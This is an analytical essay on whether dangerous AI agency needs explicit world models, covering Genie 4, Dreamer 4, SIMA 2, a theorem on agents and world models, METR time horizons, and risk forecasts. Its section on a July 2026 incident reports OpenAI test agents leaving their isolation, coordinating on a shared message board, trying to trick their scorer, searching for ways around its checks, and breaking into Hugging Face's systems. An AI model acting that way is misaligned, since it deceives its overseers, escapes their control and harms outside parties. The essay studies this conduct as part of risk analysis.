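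| Genie 4 (Google DeepMind) | Video and sound that respond to the user | A person or a separate agent |
| Waymo World Model | Simulated camera and lidar readings | The driving software |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | Video of how a scene might continue | A customer's robot or car software |
| Dreamer 4 (Google DeepMind) | Mouse and keyboard actions in Minecraft | Its own policy, working on tasks that people set |
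| SIMA 2 (Google DeepMind) | Actions in 3D games | The agent, following a person's instructions |

Some of the products in the first four rows are explicit world models by LeCun's definition, because they take an action and predict what comes next. Marble's scenes are not, at least on their own. They describe a place, and a separate physics engine has to calculate what would happen if something in it moved.

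### World Labs moves from scenes toward robots

World Labs released Marble in November 2025. It turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a 3D environment that people can explore, with solid surfaces that a physics engine can use to detect collisions. The company introduced its successor, Atlas, on September 1, 2026 and released it on November 12, according to the list in World Labs' *Research & Insights*. World Labs advertises Atlas for reconstructing scenes from photographs, designing camera movements and making game environments.

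The public evidence about Atlas mostly concerns how its output looks. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* reports that when the task was to follow a set camera path, human raters preferred Atlas to two video generators, choosing it over MiniMax H3 75% of the time and over Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. A preference test can't show whether a simulated cup would tip over when a robot pushed it. World Labs published no paper or model card with the launch.

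The company's plans extend beyond scenes. In July 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it was buying SceniX, a robotics company, and wrote that a robot must "anticipate the consequences of its actions," which is close to LeCun's wording. A week later it presented "real-to-sim-to-real," a method for training and evaluating robot policies. In its taxonomy essay, the company predicts that the three categories will merge into one model that can render a place, simulate it and plan actions in it.

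World Labs says that model is a long way off. It writes that almost all recent robot demonstrations took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few kinds of objects and short tasks. It also describes the field as betting that a rich enough model of the world is all an agent needs. An agent also needs an objective, and World Labs says little in the essay about where that would come from.

World Labs no longer controls its own direction. In September, Oreskovic reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (2026) that the chipmaker AMD would buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock, partly to help AMD design chips for robots and self-driving cars. AMD had completed the purchase by mid-November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), and Li became its chief scientist. A chipmaker earns money when many other companies build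 robots, so World Labs' research may be used mainly by AMD's customers. If so, dozens of companies would choose the objectives of the systems built with it.

### Simulators that respond to actions

Google DeepMind began developing its Genie models partly because it lacked environments for training agents. When it announced Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied environments had long held back the training of general agents (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 2 could sustain a generated world for up to 20 seconds, and Genie 3, released in August 2025, could do so for several minutes.

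Google announced the newest version, Genie 4, on October 27 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then moves through it and changes it by typing, such as by adding rain or a new character. The worlds now have sound, and characters can talk to the user.

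Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* also lists what the model does badly. It supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, less than its predecessor. Objects can shift or change as a simulation runs, especially when the user moves around a lot. Accurately simulating several independent agents that affect one another remains a research problem. An agent that planned with Genie 4 would therefore have detailed but short and unreliable predictions, which would be worst when other people were involved.

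Genie has no goal in these worlds. When Google tested Genie 3 with an agent from its SIMA line, it gave goals only to the agent. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes the company as saying that Genie 3 "simulates the future based on the agent's actions" and has no information about the agent's goal. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, two of the researchers said they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, although many people would first think of games.

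Waymo, the self-driving company that shares a parent with Google DeepMind, uses the technology more narrowly, to test its driving software. The encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)* dates Waymo's adaptation of Genie 3, called the Waymo World Model, to February 2026. The model generates matching camera and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser light) for events that Waymo's cars rarely meet. The driving software is an agent with real power to act, since it steers cars on public roads, but it had that power before Waymo had this simulator.

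Nvidia offers its Cosmos generator to companies that build robots and vehicles. A customer can connect it to a planner to make an agent, but the agent may not be competent. The V-JEPA 2 team connected such a generator to a planner for a robot arm and got poor results.

### How Dreamer 4 learned from imagined practice

In imagination training, a policy learns by trial and error inside a world model's predictions, without access to the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this method to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, smelt the iron, and make an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds.

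The method works as follows:

1. **Learn the simulator.** The researchers started with 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including every key press and mouse movement. One network learned to compress each frame of video. A second learned to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's action.
2. **Imitate the players.** They added a policy that copied what people did when they carried out each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. They also added a reward model, which learned to recognize when a task was complete.
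3. **Practice in the simulator.** Each practice run began from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose an action, the simulator predicted the next frame, the policy chose again, and so on. The reward model scored the imagined frames, and the policy adjusted its choices to score higher.
4. **Play the real game.** The finished agent played 1,000 one-hour games in new, randomly generated worlds, starting with nothing.

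The adjustment in the third step depends on the difference

A = R − v

R is the score of what followed the action in the imagined run, v is the score the network had predicted from that point, and A is R minus v. Training makes the action more likely if A is zero or more, and less likely if A is negative. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of A, so a large success has no more effect than a small one.

R multiplies each reward by 0.997 for every step of delay, so later rewards count less. With 20 steps a second, a reward loses half its weight about every 12 seconds. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for practically nothing, so the agent needs nearer goals.

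A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, much as a planner can. Hafner and colleagues took three precautions against this. They designed the network so the simulator's predictions couldn't depend on the policy's task. Otherwise the simulator might have learned that a request for a diamond usually comes before a diamond appears. While adding the policy, they also kept training the simulator on ordinary footage, because clips selected for success would have made its predictions too optimistic. And they penalized the policy for departing from the behavior it had copied from people.

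The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item. VPT is an older OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, using another network's estimates of the players' actions. Gemma 3 is a Google language model that also accepts images, and Hafner and colleagues trained it further to imitate Minecraft players.

| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before practice | Dreamer 4 after practice |
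|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in about seven of its 1,000 games, and no other agent in the comparison found any. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest items and made no real difference to the easy ones. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to about 13.

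However, more than half of the improvement over imitation from scratch came before any practice. An agent that imitated people with an ordinary new network made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games. Starting from the network that had learned to predict Minecraft raised this to 16.9%, which also beat Gemma 3. This supports LeCun's view that predicting video teaches a network things useful for acting. But Dreamer 4's network had been trained on Minecraft itself, while most of Gemma 3's training had been on other things.

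An earlier version, Dreamer 3, was better at finding diamonds. All of the Dreamer 3 agents trained for *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found them within 100 million steps. But they practiced in the real game for around 1,400 hours and had simplified commands for making tools, whereas Dreamer 4 didn't play the game until its test. Learning without real-world practice matters more for robots than for Minecraft, because a half-trained robot can break things or hurt someone.

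People also did most of the long-range planning. During the test, a program gave Dreamer 4 a list of 25 steps that the researchers had written, from mining logs to mining diamonds. With this guidance, the version of the agent that had not yet practiced made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games. A similar version that received no information about tasks did so in 0.1%. The agent learned to carry out a long strategy that people had supplied, although Hafner and colleagues describe the diamond result as a success at long-horizon strategy. They name the automatic discovery of subgoals as future work.

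The simulator was a clear advance. People completed 14 of 16 small tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. However, Dreamer 4's simulator had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

The simulator also needed few recordings of actions. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the simulator all the video but the actions for only 100 hours of it. By one measure of image accuracy, it got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and by another it got the full benefit. It could predict the effects of actions even in two regions of the game for which it had seen only video. If this also works outside games, developers could train a simulator mostly on ordinary internet video and add a small set of robot recordings, as the V-JEPA 2 team did.

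### Why a simulator without goals can still add to the danger

A simulator can make agents more capable by giving them unlimited practice. Dreamer 4's simulator ran slightly faster than the game on a single graphics processor, so a thousand processors could generate about 2.7 years of play in a day. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a summary of a machine-learning conference keynote, describes the hope of an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

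Robotics companies have a strong incentive to train robots in simulation. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* points out that they can't rely only on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. A team that wants to teach a robot trick shots can film people trying for six hours, or let the robot practice in an accurate simulation.

Simulated practice also makes some things safer. Waymo can put its software through a near-collision thousands of times without hurting anyone. But simulation would also help someone who wanted an agent to rehearse a break-in, because practice in a simulated building is inexpensive and failed attempts don't set off real alarms.

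What an agent can learn this way depends on what the simulator gets right. World Labs warns that AI-generated scenes can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, which leads to nonsensical physics. A robot that practiced in such a scene could learn habits that fail in a real kitchen. Genie 4 has difficulty simulating several independent agents, so practice in its worlds would teach an agent more about moving through an office than about deceiving the people who work there. Text-based simulators may be better for learning deception.

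Simulators can also be hard to find in the finished product. Dreamer 4 uses its simulator to learn, but in the real game its policy picks each action without simulating the consequences, which LeCun calls acting in Mode 1. An inspector who looked only for a planner that searches through predicted futures would miss Dreamer 4, even though a world model shaped its behavior.

### Language models inside the world-model projects

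The claim that AI risk would relocate to programs that build explicit world models depends on those programs being separate from the ones that build language models. Google DeepMind has both kinds of program, and they increasingly share systems.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent that uses Gemini to play 3D games with a person. Google DeepMind (2025) placed it in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated and reported that it could find its way around, understand instructions and take sensible steps toward goals. SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations and then improved through trial and error, with feedback from Gemini. Gemini, a language model, was part of the agent and helped determine what counted as success, while Genie 3 supplied the surroundings.

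Genie 4 also contains Gemini models. Gemini Omni, which generates media, keeps the simulations realistic in look and behavior, and other Gemini models do reasoning that helps keep a world consistent. Google DeepMind says agents like SIMA could learn new skills in Genie 4's worlds, but presents this as a future use.

Its robotics demonstration almost reverses the roles that LeCun would expect. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, wrote a plan with several steps for a robot, and Genie 4, a world model, received the steps as captions while it generated a video of what the plan might look like. The video is weak evidence that Gemini can plan well, because a caption that describes a robot picking up a tube may lead Genie to show the robot succeeding even if a real arm would have failed. The page gives no success rate on a physical robot.

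Dreamer 4 fits the relocation claim better, because it learned from pixels and actions and its tasks were identified only by number. But Hafner and colleagues note that written instructions could easily replace the numbers, and they want future versions to understand language. They also did the work at Google DeepMind. If a later system based on Dreamer 4 became dangerous, that would support LeCun's account of what language models lack, but the company responsible would also be a maker of leading language models.

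### Companies that want agents to learn from experience

Ineffable Intelligence may fit the relocation claim better than World Labs does. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded it to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of human text. He also helped build MuZero, which learned its own model of games such as chess and Go and used that model to search for good moves. MuZero was therefore a world-model agent in the full sense, although only within games.

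Silver and Richard Sutton, the designer of Dyna, set out the broader idea in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents that keep adapting over long streams of experience and pursue long-term goals. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or an exam result, and people would help choose which effects count. They also suggest that agents could use a world model to predict the results of their actions.

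This plan addresses lasting objectives and continued learning, which the simulator companies mostly leave out. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. They also see some protection in the time that real experience takes. For example, a new drug still needs a trial, however clever the agent that designed it. Good simulators would weaken that protection wherever they could replace real experience, which is one reason the two kinds of company matter more in combination than separately.

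A research plan doesn't show that a company can build the agent it describes, however. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear way to win, while a company that deploys an agent among people has to decide what to reward. Ineffable Intelligence's approach could fail because that is hard to specify, which is also why LeCun's cost function is hard to write.

### Which group could produce a dangerous agent?

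The next table applies the five counts introduced earlier. The last row describes a proposal by Silver and Sutton, so it can't be compared directly with the results in the other rows.

| Group | Breadth of prediction | Planning length | Lasting objectives | Learning after deployment | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene generators | Shapes and appearance of places | None | None | None shown | None |
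| Generative simulators | Many kinds of scene, but weak on several interacting agents | None of their own | None | None shown | None until someone connects them |
| Dreamer 4 | One game | Seconds, or about 20 minutes with a list written by people | Only the current task | None | Game controls |
| SIMA 2 | Many games, plus Gemini's general knowledge | Tasks with several steps | Goals from a user | Self-improvement during training | Game controls |
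| Agents that learn from experience, as proposed | Whatever they encounter | Months or years | Central to the plan | Central to the plan | Broad |

Scene generators and simulators don't evaluate outcomes against objectives, so they are not a plausible source of dangerous agency by themselves, though they could contribute to it if they are used to build agents. Dreamer 4 chooses its own actions, but it is limited to a single game and depends on people for its strategy. Scaling it up to the physical world would not solve the problem of predicting people.

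SIMA 2 is closer to acting outside games than the table might suggest. Gemini, the model it is built on, already has broad knowledge of people and institutions, and developers don't need better simulators to give a language-model agent access to email or a code runner. The games limit what SIMA 2 can do, but a company could remove that limit with ordinary engineering. Better simulators would add skill in physical settings and much more practice.

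The most plausible source of risk in this group is therefore a large laboratory that combines a language model, a simulator and a robot, and Google DeepMind has all three. Companies whose systems learn from experience are the next most plausible source for now. They are trying to build the long-lived, goal-seeking agents that would worry Byrnes most, but they still have to show that their methods work outside games.

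## Must dangerous agency wait for an explicit world model?

Dangerous agency probably doesn't have to wait for an explicit world model. An agent that can reach many different long-range goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, as a 2025 theorem proves for simple environments. But it can hold that knowledge in the same network that chooses the actions. Language-model agents now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. There is much less evidence that they can do the same outside software, where it is harder to check whether an action worked.

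### What the theorem assumes

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could become good at many tasks without learning a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it could. He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at what happens and react instead of predicting it.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can see the full state, the probabilities never change, and any state can eventually be reached from any other.

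The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training, so it can apply to an agent without a planner.

A goal is a list of subgoals to reach in order, or several such lists joined by "or." For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest list.

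Finally, the agent has to be reasonably competent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the largest fraction by which this agent's success rate may fall below the best possible agent's. If the best possible robot would repair or report the fault 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must do so at least 60% of the time.

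### How an agent's choices reveal what it can predict

Suppose a delivery robot often uses a door that sticks 30% of the time. Researchers don't know this figure and can't look inside the robot's network. They can only give the robot goals and watch what it does.

The researchers offer the robot two ways to succeed over its next ten attempts at the door. It can turn left first and succeed if the door sticks at most r times, or turn right first and succeed if the door sticks more than r times. The robot can't influence the door, so it should choose the turn that matches the more likely outcome. They repeat the offer with different values of r.

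| r | Chance that the door sticks at most r times | Chance that it sticks more than r times | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at r = 3. It would switch there only if the door's true rate of sticking were between about 26% and 36%, so the switch reveals the rate even though the agent never states a number. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the switch comes at r = 30, and the range narrows to about 29.6% to 30.6%. The researchers can repeat this for every state, action and next state to reconstruct the whole table of probabilities, which is a world model by LeCun's definition.

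A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point. If δ were 0.5, the robot could turn either way at r = 2 or r = 3, because the less likely outcome is still more than half as likely as the other. The theorem limits the error this can cause:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. Each attempt at the door adds two subgoals to n, one for reaching the door and one for the result. If P is 50% and the agent is as good as possible, P̂ is within 10 percentage points of P when n is 51 and within 1 point when n is 5,001. An agent with a δ of 0.9 can fail far more often, but P̂ is still within 10 points when n is 501. An agent that reaches very long goals even occasionally must therefore have learned a lot about its environment.

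The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door sticks only 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 101 is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the probability being estimated. So an agent can be competent enough to carry out long plans and still not know about a rare danger.

Richens and his co-authors also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's main assumption. They trained the agents on recordings of random behavior in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals.

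### Random choices, hidden states and partial knowledge

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that sometimes acts at random also reveals the probabilities, as long as δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, the robot could toss a coin before every turn and reveal nothing.

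The second assumption is that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to. It needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it picks the more likely outcome. Cifuentes cautions that the result might fail if agents had to hurry. It can also fail if their goals concern what they observe instead of the true state. Real agents usually have deadlines and often judge success by what they observe, so this extension is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

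Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. Given a choice between the door jamming once (a 30% chance) and opening three times in a row (34%), the robot would pick the three openings. But it would prefer one jam to four openings in a row (24%). These two choices alone place the jam rate between about 28% and 32%.

A different problem is that no real agent is equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that looks only at its goal and the current state will violate any regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. Strong performance on those goals shows that the agent predicts the transition accurately, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. A web task, for example, may depend mainly on logging in. This makes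 the theorem more relevant to risk, because an agent with a harmful plan has to predict only the steps in that plan.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that someone could extract predictions from a competent agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the agent uses those predictions to plan. An agent might have learned good habits from a planner without ever comparing alternatives itself. This distinction matters to an engineer who wants to inspect the agent's plans, but it matters little to anyone the agent harms, because habits that reliably lead to a distant goal have the same result as planning.

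The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. If every goal depends only on what happens right after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices need not reveal any of the probabilities. A robot whose goal is to get through one of two doors on its first move has to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely. The theorem depends on how far away an agent's goals are, not on how much it produces at each step. So a language-model agent that finishes a project after thousands of tokens is not short-sighted in this sense, even though it produces one token at a time.

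The theorem therefore supports LeCun's view that capable agents need to predict consequences, and the paper presents it as a reason to build explicit world models. But it undermines the premise that the predictions must come from a separate component. It also doesn't prove that today's language models contain a good world model, because nobody has shown that they satisfy the regret bound. The dispute then depends on whether language-model agents can reach long-range goals in practice.

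### How long a task can language-model agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. If a system succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is about one hour, however quickly the system works.

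The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

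The exact numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they would take people instead of measuring it. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

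Equal multiples don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early progress was less impressive than it looked, but the systems of 2026 are well past that easier range.

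These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language-model agents can't pursue a goal over many steps. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because an agent can finish a long task partly by trial and error. It can run its code, read the error message and try something else, much as Brooks suggested. The time horizon also measures how long a task takes a person, and those hours can't be converted into the number of subgoals in the theorem.

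### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of foresight, because the agents had to coordinate their work and choose their own subgoals. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

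The attack was thus several steps removed from the goal. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the group.

The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways around this check, which didn't exist. Their model of the scorer was wrong, but they could hardly have planned around its response without predicting one.

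LeCun could reply that hundreds of agents working in parallel can discover a lot by trial and error. Some of the attack looks like that. Trial and error explains less well why agents would give up their own chance of success for information that others might use later, although other agents had pressed some of them to do so.

The incident doesn't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own. Their shared goal came from the test, and their activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended and the break-in had produced little of use. But a goal that lasted a few days was enough for them to break into another company's systems, and they did it without a JEPA or other separate predictor of physical states.

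### Is software a special case?

Critics can accept all of this and reply that software is unusually easy to predict and check. A program usually gives the same result for the same input. An agent can often test its work in seconds and undo a mistake, so it needs less foresight than someone who runs a factory or negotiates a contract. Developers can also train models by trial and error on millions of automatically scored problems.

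Good evidence supports this reply. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may have accelerated less on work whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

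Real work seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks, even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These comparisons use estimates for METR's measure instead of direct tests, so the exact ratios may be off, but errors of a few percent wouldn't remove a gap that large.

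The theorem also partly supports the critics. Richens and his co-authors note that an agent can be reliably competent over long periods only where it can feasibly learn how the environment works. An agent that is skilled with software may therefore not be skilled with people or institutions.

The reply succeeds against the claim that language-model agents can already do anything a dangerous agent might need to do, since they may be unable to deceive a regulator for a year or run a laboratory without help. It does much less to show that they are safe. Breaking into computers is a software task, and success is often easy to check. Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on software, so an agent could do serious harm using only its software skills, which are its strongest.

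The reply also helps the relocation claim less than it might seem to. Quick feedback about people and institutions is scarce for everyone. A company that builds an explicit world model of how regulators behave has as few clear, repeatable results to learn from as a company that trains a language model. A separate component would give it a place to store its predictions but wouldn't supply the missing data.

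### Language-model agents with text-based world models

Developers can also combine the two approaches. A text-based world model reads a description of a situation and a proposed action, then predicts the result in words. For example, before an agent clicks a button on a web page, the model might predict what the next page will show, so that the agent can reconsider the click.

This kind of help has been unreliable so far. Zhao and colleagues found mixed results when they tested predictive guardrails. They also summarize earlier work on text-based world models. *From Word to World* found that the usefulness of these models depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the agent's behavior the training data covers. Qian and co-authors found that agents may seldom consult such a model or may misread its predictions. Agents didn't consistently do better even when the researchers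 required them to simulate their actions first.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models rarely consulted an optional predictor during simulated household chores. Gemini-3.7-Flash consulted it in 16% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 7%, while GLM-5.3-Flash almost never did and GPT-5.6-Terra never did. With the predictor available, Qwen's score on one measure of unsafe actions fell from 21.8% to 17.4%, and it finished just as many chores. But GPT's share of chores completed safely dropped from 27.5% to 22%, although it never used the predictor. Differences of this size may therefore come from chance or the extra instructions, not from the predictions.

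One possible reason for the weak results is that the same language model usually served as both agent and predictor, so its predictions gave the agent little new information. The predictions were explicit in that the software generated them in a separate step, but they came from the same network that chose the actions. The test was therefore closer to adding a second round of reasoning than to adding a new source of knowledge.

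Text-based world models may be more useful for training than for advice. Qwen-AgentWorld, which Zhao and colleagues mention, predicts how digital environments of many kinds respond to an agent, so that agents can practice on its predictions. As with Dreamer 4, the trained agent might then work without the simulator.

### Does risk relocate if the approaches merge?

The boundary between the two approaches may also disappear inside the network. Zhu explains that a single model can both predict and act if it learns to fill in whichever part of a record is missing. It can predict the next state from the current state and an action, or predict which action would lead from the current state to a goal. Whether such a model counts as a world model or an agent depends on how the surrounding software uses it.

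When a laboratory adds a world model to its language-model agent, the agent keeps the abilities it already had, including its ability to break into computers. "Relocation" is therefore a poor description of a field like this, because it suggests that danger moves from one group of research programs to another.

Programs that build explicit world models could still become the source of some physical risks. If JEPA-based robots learned to work reliably in unfamiliar buildings while robots run by language models did not, the danger from capable robots would come mainly from the JEPA programs. That would be a reason to watch AMI Labs and its competitors more closely while watching language-model agents as closely as before.

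## How should forecasts change if the objection is right?

If the missing-world-model objection is right, the risk of catastrophe is probably somewhat lower in the next few years but may be higher over the next two decades. How forecasts should change depends on how soon another kind of AI arrives, how dangerous it is, and whether people would have built it anyway. Even if correct, the objection doesn't justify the common conclusion that dangerous AI is too far off to plan for.

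### Splitting the forecast

Let p be the probability that language models suffice, meaning that developers can turn them into agents capable of long, harmful plans without adding an explicit world model. Someone who fully accepts the objection would set p at zero. The risk of catastrophe by a given date is then

R = p × A_L × D_L + (1 − p) × A_W × D_W

A_L is the chance that such agents arrive by that date if language models suffice, and D_L is the chance that they cause a catastrophe once they arrive. A_W and D_W are the same two chances for world-model agents if language models don't suffice.

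The inputs in this table are invented to show how the formula works. The danger is set higher for world-model agents because Byrnes and others think nobody knows how to write a safe cost function for a very capable planner.

| Input | By 2030 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| A_L (arrival, language models) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A_W (arrival, world models) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D_L (danger, language models) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
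| D_W (danger, world models) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If p is 0.7, the risk by 2030 is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 plus 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 4.4%. The next table gives the results for other values of p.

| p | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 15.0% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 18.0% |

If a forecaster came to accept most of the objection and lowered p from 0.7 to 0.3, their estimate of the risk by 2030 would fall by less than one percentage point, and their estimate of the risk by 2045 would rise by four points.

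Lowering p reduces the risk whenever A_L × D_L is greater than A_W × D_W. For 2030, these products are 5% and 3%, so lowering p reduces the risk. It would instead raise the risk if the chance that world-model agents arrive by 2030 (A_W) were above about 17%, if their danger (D_W) were above 50%, or if the danger from language models (D_L) were below 6%. For 2045, the products are 8% and 18%, so lowering p raises the risk, unless world-model agents have less than a 27% chance of arriving or less than a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both arrival chances rise in a straight line between the two dates, the two products become equal about two and a half years after 2030.

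The formula also assumes that language models do no catastrophic harm if they fall short of what p requires. This assumption favors the objection, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. If language models that fall short still have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the risk by then is 5% for every value of p, and the objection no longer lowers near-term risk.

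### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden change

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but he is far more worried about AI risk than most people who think they will. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a different approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, by which he roughly means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid jump in an AI system's abilities.

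Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome, and a brain that evolved for life on the African savannah has since invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence," a learning algorithm that researchers haven't found yet. In an interview in early 2026, he said he expected ordinary reinforcement learning built on a better learning algorithm and world model. Such a system would be a world-model agent, though not necessarily a JEPA.

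Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, which he estimates is less than a thousandth of what the leading language models needed in 2022. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the figure at millions of person-years.

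The second estimate depends on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that doesn't learn this way has to reach human understanding before it is very useful. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more. The new kind of AI would therefore look unimpressive for most of its development.

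Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. This could even happen within a week, during a single training run. He also doubts that developers would release the early versions. Because training would be cheap, they would have little need for revenue, and their engineers could accomplish more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

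The timing is much less certain. Byrnes tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years," which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He is skeptical of anything sooner, but he doesn't rule out a shorter or longer wait.

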